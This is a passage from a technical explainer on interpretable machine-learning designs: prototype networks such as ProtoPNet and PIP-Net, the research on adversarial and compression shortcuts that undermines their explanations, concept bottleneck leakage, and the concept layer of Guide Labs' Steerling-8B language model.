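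|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 0.02 | 3.93 | 1.0 | 3.93 |
| Beak | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| Wing | 5 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Class score | | | | 5.41 |

Training has three stages. It first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together, with a loss that pulls patches towards the prototypes of their own class and pushes them away from those of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of its class. Finally, it tunes the class weights and pushes unneeded ones towards zero.

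The second stage replaces each prototype's vector in the formula with the exact vector of a real training patch, so the software can display that patch as the prototype's picture. Unlike prototypes that researchers choose after training, which only illustrate a network, these take part in every decision.

### An exact sum and an uncertain picture

The 5.41 in the example is the class score itself, and the three contributions add up to it exactly, so breaking down the score requires no attribution method or baseline. But the sum would be just as exact if every weight in the network were random, so its exactness is not evidence that the row labelled "crest" has anything to do with crests.

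That label comes from a picture that depends on two assumptions the arithmetic does not support. The first is that each cell in ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid of similarities summarizes the pixels directly beneath it. ProtoPNet relies on this when it enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values to mark the matching region. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) points out that a cell's vector depends on a much larger area. The paper also traces the similarity back to the pixels with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. For a red-breasted merganser, this highlighted the beak, while ProtoPNet's box showed the back of the head.

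The other assumption concerns why the patches match. Two patches with nearly the same vector may share a colour, a shape, a texture or something that no person would notice, and the similarity of 3.93 does not indicate which. A user who sees two red crests side by side will probably supply a reason, much as people do with heatmaps.

### Moving a head to a stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) stated in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's pictures work as explanations only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person sees them as similar. They tested both directions of this requirement on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

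To test whether a high similarity means that two patches look alike, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that ProtoPNet had matched to a sensible place, such as a head. They then searched for a small change to the pixels that would maximize

(average similarity in the new place) − (average similarity in the old place)

Each pixel could change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%, which is too little for people to see. After these changes, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than it had given the real head. It still classified the altered photographs correctly, so a user would have seen the right species with an absurd explanation.

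To measure how often this works, the researchers tried to move each of the five most similar prototypes for each of 200 photographs. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one prototype moved. They also tested networks trained on deliberately altered images, a common defence against adversarial examples.

| Image network | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Photographs with a moved prototype |
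|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

These rates show that the network's similarity scores can rise without any visible resemblance. They do not describe everyday use, because ordinary photographs do not contain noise optimized against the network. The defence reduced the problem considerably but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

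### What compression did to the prototypes

In their other experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues randomly chose half of the 200 species and saved their images as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves faint traces that people barely notice. Such a difference could arise by accident if a team collected its images from two sources. The researchers trained ProtoPNets on the mixture, then compared similarity scores for test images of the compressed species with and without compression.

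The scores of the best-matching prototypes dropped sharply without compression, although the compressed and uncompressed images looked the same. The scores shrank by different proportions, so different prototypes scored highest. With ResNet-18 as the image network, accuracy was 80.2% on test images compressed in the same pattern as the training images and 44.8% on the uncompressed originals. The network had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species.

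The explanations showed patches of birds, so a user could not have learned this from them. The clue was spread throughout each patch, and a picture of a wing looks much the same with or without it. Attribution methods had similar trouble with blurred backgrounds in the tests with planted shortcuts. Here the shortcut remained hidden even though the network's own decision process produced the explanation.

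Giving each training image a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species, was a simple remedy that worked fairly well. Accuracy was 74.7% on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the original one. The prototype scores also became much steadier, though not completely steady. But someone has to suspect compression before they can use this remedy.

### Do the explanations help people?

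In 2022, Kim, Meister and colleagues used HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) to test four explanation methods with nearly 1,000 participants. Two of the methods were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which replaces ProtoPNet's weighted sum with a decision tree that branches on whether a prototype is present. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for several possible labels and had to pick the correct label.

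In one study, explanations made people trust the model's predictions, including wrong ones, and participants had difficulty telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked, and their ratings often differed from the model's. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example in which ProtoTree gave similarities between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person.

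Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found the same kinds of mismatch in individual cases. A prototype of skis from the "snowmobile" class matched wheels, tracks and even the whole vehicle. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed its neck. When the researchers rotated a grebe photograph by 25 degrees, one of the three closest prototypes was a piece of background from another species. ProtoTree took the same path through its tree for the rotated photograph, so this problem does not affect every design. The researchers selected these cases by eye, but participants in their user study also did not consider many of the prototypes useful.

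These results concern what a person can do with the sum, and they are consistent with the sum being exact. Rudin's argument assumes that the person can understand its terms.

### Later prototype models

Elhadri and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on prototype-based models from 2019 to 2025, 42 of them about images and only two about text. They list the quality and number of prototypes as the main problem. An explanation with few prototypes is easier to read, but a larger number lets the model learn more meaningful ones. Prototypes also often show background or duplicate each other, and training the same design again can yield different prototypes. This variation is a separate problem from identifiability, because each training run produces a different network with its own exact sum, but it matters to anyone who reads the prototypes as facts about birds.

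Prototypes have exposed shortcuts too. A later design called PIP-Net, trained to classify skin lesions, learned a prototype for the coloured patches that appeared only in images of benign lesions. A person can spot this shortcut at once because it is a visible object in a specific place in the image. Another design, ProtoPDebug, lets people flag such prototypes and then penalizes the network if it learns them again.

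Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with PIP-Net and ProtoPool, which lets classes share prototypes, on four datasets using 22 measures. The table gives average results for the bird photographs. A prototype counts as active in an image if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity.

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
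| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

An explanation that shows a user three or four of 1,348 active prototypes omits nearly all of them. Deleting prototypes that focus on the background, as ProtoPNet's developers had suggested, slightly lowered accuracy and removed only about 5% of the prototypes. Schlinge and colleagues infer that prototypes without a clear link to one class still play a significant role in the network's decisions. In all three models, a single prototype tended to respond to several parts of the bird.

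They also tested whether a picture covers what its prototype responds to, by adding noise outside the highlighted area and measuring how much the similarity changed. They used the more precise relevance method rather than ProtoPNet's enlarged grid. The pictures were most accurate for PIP-Net, while ProtoPNet's prototypes depended on wider areas than the pictures showed.

The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers trained all three with a common setup, and their accuracies on the bird and car datasets were 5 to 10% below the originally published ones. They gave PIP-Net a grid of 7 by 7 cells instead of its usual 28 by 28.

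PIP-Net did much worse when Turbé and colleagues tested it on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose distinguishing parts are known exactly. Because the birds are artificial, researchers can remove a beak without leaving a grey square in the image, which avoids one weakness of ordinary removal tests. PIP-Net scored zero on the measure of whether explanations pick out the parts that distinguish a class, although its prototypes were very consistent. A prototype that always marks a wing is easy to read, but it is a poor explanation if the network told two species apart by their beaks.

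The prototypes on display often account for less than half of the final score, according to Turbé and colleagues. In one recent model, ProtoViT, an average of 504 prototypes contributed to each FunnyBirds decision. They propose printing the share on every explanation:

share explained = contributions of the displayed prototypes / total class score

A class score of 10 might consist of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 from three displayed prototypes and 7 from hundreds of small terms. The sum is exact, but a user who sees only the three prototypes sees 30% of the score.

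Their own model, ProtoFM, reduces this problem by using fewer prototypes, about six per decision. It adds a small prototype layer of roughly a million trainable values to a large pretrained network whose weights stay fixed, which also answers the objection that readable designs cannot build on existing networks. On the bird photographs, it reached 86.3%, compared with 89.6% for the same kind of pretrained network with an ordinary final layer. On cars, it did better, with 92.4% against 88.2%. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, it scored 86.1 against 88.4, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

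The loss in accuracy varies by task and can be small. ProtoFM had the best overall explanation score on FunnyBirds, 0.92, but its developers ran that comparison and designed some of the other measures. Its prototypes were less consistent than PIP-Net's. ProtoFM also keeps the large network fixed, so nearly all of the computation remains outside the readable part.

*Beyond Patches* takes a different route. In this paper, Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) replace ProtoPNet's fixed patches with regions whose shape the network learns, so that a prototype can cover a whole fender or grille. Their class score has two parts:

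class score = W₁ · (similarities to prototypes) + W₂ · (features from outside the prototype regions) + constant

The second term accounts for useful evidence that does not belong to any shared part. Because no prototype contributes to this term, the larger it is, the less of the score the prototypes explain.

### A prototype model that imitates a language model

Prototype explanations can also describe a model that was not built for them. In *Learning to Explain*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) train a surrogate, a separate prototype model called ProtoSurE, to copy the labels that a language model gives to texts. LIME fits a simple surrogate around a single input, whereas ProtoSurE covers all inputs of a task.

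ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences and turns each into a vector with its own text encoder. It compares each vector with a set of prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities, as ProtoPNet does. It displays each prototype as the training sentence closest to it. In the paper's example, sentences that resemble prototypes about cleanliness, service and breakfast add 0.87, 0.70 and 0.45 to a hotel review's score for "positive", for a total of 2.02.

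That sum is exact for ProtoSurE. The language model that labelled the review has its own encoder and layers, and no prototypes. ProtoSurE is trained to give the same label, but two models can do that for different reasons. For example, if the switches in the two-switch unit were always on or off together in the training data, a surrogate that used only the first switch would agree with the unit on every example. Its explanation would be exact and readable but would leave out the second switch, which can turn on the unit by itself.

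Across four language models and four datasets, ProtoSurE predicted the language model's label 89.6% of the time on average. Agreement was higher on some tasks, reaching about 97% to 99% on hotel reviews for one Llama model. On average, though, ProtoSurE explained a label that the language model had not given in roughly one case in ten, which is almost exactly the situation in Rudin's argument. A user can detect these disagreements by comparing the two labels, but it is harder to notice when ProtoSurE matches the label for the wrong reason.

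Wei and colleagues tried to bring ProtoSurE's reasons closer to the language model's by giving it the language model's attribution scores, so that it puts more weight on the words that seem to have influenced that model. On six removal-based measures, ProtoSurE had an average rank of 1.55 among five methods, and Integrated Gradients came next with 2.46. This is some evidence that the sentences ProtoSurE selects influence the language model, but not that the language model compares them with anything like a prototype of cleanliness. The comparison may favour ProtoSurE, because the other methods score single tokens and the researchers had to add up those scores to get sentence scores.

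### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Instead of letting a network find its own prototypes and then guessing what they mean, developers can decide the terms in advance. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts a list of named concepts from the input and then predicts the label from that list alone:

input x → concepts c → label y

The concepts could be wing colour and beak shape for birds, or signs such as bone spurs for knee X-rays. Training needs examples labelled for every concept, and it minimizes the errors on both the concepts and the final label. If the last step is a weighted sum, each concept's contribution can be calculated exactly, as in ProtoPNet. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that value and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections improved accuracy significantly.

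The names are only as good as the values behind them. Most of these models pass on a concept as a number between 0 and 1, and a number can carry more than a yes or a no. Suppose two species, A and B, both have red breasts, and "red breast" is the only concept available. Nothing in the concept separates them. But the part of the network that predicts concepts can learn to output 0.91 for A and 0.96 for B. Both values count as "yes", so the error on the concept is small, and the last layer can tell the species apart with

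score of B − score of A = 200 × (c − 0.935)

which is −5 for A and +5 for B. This is information leakage. The model identifies both species almost perfectly, and its explanation for each is "red breast". The real reason, perhaps the shape of the tail, has passed through the bottleneck under another name.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If an expert confirms that the bird has a red breast by setting c to 1, the difference becomes +13, and the model chooses B whichever species the bird is.

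Training on the final label encourages leakage because, when the named concepts are not enough to determine the label, any extra information that passes through the concept values reduces the error. Developers can prevent this by rounding each concept to 0 or 1, but this loses accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. They can also train the two steps separately so that the label does not influence the concepts, but an uncertain concept value can still happen to reflect other properties of the input.

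Another option is to give the missing information its own channel. Madsen and colleagues describe concept bottleneck generative models, which add an "unknown" part u next to the named concepts c and penalize overlap between the directions of the two. This discourages the network from encoding extra information in the named concepts. But the penalty does not make the two parts independent, because their activations can rise and fall together even when their directions are at right angles, just as height and weight can be correlated when plotted on perpendicular axes.

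### The concept layer in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs language model mentioned in the section on feature attribution, applies this idea to text generation. A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, and no labelled collection that large existed, so the company built a labelling system called Atlas. It extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to label passages with them. Atlas labelled over a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic writing.

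The concept layer sits between the transformer and the last step, which turns a list of numbers h into a score for every possible token. That last step is linear. The score of token y is h · W_y, where W_y is a fixed list of weights for that token. If the concept layer writes h as a sum, the score therefore splits into the same pieces. In simplified form, with c_j as the strength of concept j, e_j as its direction, and u for everything without a name:

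h = Σ_j c_j e_j + u

score of y = Σ_j c_j (e_j · W_y) + u · W_y

If the next token is "loan" and its score is 7, the concept "banking" might contribute 3, "household budgets" 1.5 and the unnamed part 2.5. These contributions add up exactly to the score, and computing them requires neither a gradient nor the approximate copy of some layers that circuit tracing uses.

The same structure makes it easy to change the model's behaviour. Removing "banking" lowers the score of "loan" at that position by exactly 3. The effect of the removal on a whole answer is less predictable, because later tokens depend on earlier ones.

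### What Guide Labs reports about the cost

In Steerling-8B, the concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that the same design would account for less than 1% in the largest models. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. On standard benchmarks, it scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

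The 10% gap may not be due to the concepts, because the other models also differ in training data, in computation and often in how they generate text. The company's smaller training runs give a better comparison. They cover a thousandfold range of computation and include two kinds of language model, each with and without the concept layer. The layer caused a small penalty that stayed constant as scale increased.

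In the same runs, larger models predicted the concepts more accurately, separated named from unnamed information more cleanly and made more of each prediction through the concepts. If these trends continued at larger scales, they would undercut the claim that readable models fall further behind as the task gets harder, which is the usual objection to Rudin's argument. But even the largest runs used far less computation than the most capable models.

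All of these figures come from Guide Labs, which built the model, the concept library and the measures of interpretability. Someone outside the company could check whether the measures depend on the concept names being right by training a small version of the model with the concept labels shuffled among the passages. The scores would still split into exact contributions, so the exact sum cannot test the names. Any measure that stayed equally high would not be testing them either.

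### Before the concepts

The decomposition covers only the final step of the computation. The transformer layers below determine how strongly each concept is active, and they are as hard to interpret as those of any other language model. If the concept "credit risk" contributed 3 points to a refusal by Steerling-8B, that figure would accurately describe the last step, but it would not show whether the applicant's debts or their postcode had activated the concept.

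The model's masking scores partly address this, since a user can hide the postcode and see whether the score falls. But, as with occlusion, hiding only the postcode may change nothing if the street name reveals the same neighbourhood. Even a complete list of the words that mattered would not show how the layers combined them.

A concept can also respond to more than its name suggests. Atlas labels passages rather than single tokens, so the model may learn to activate "credit risk" for whatever tends to appear in passages about credit, including features of the writing style. As with any other unit, a user can check for this by looking at weaker activations as well as the strongest ones. Researchers would still have to patch and ablate the earlier layers to find out what they do, as in a network without a concept layer, and could still miss a backup pathway.
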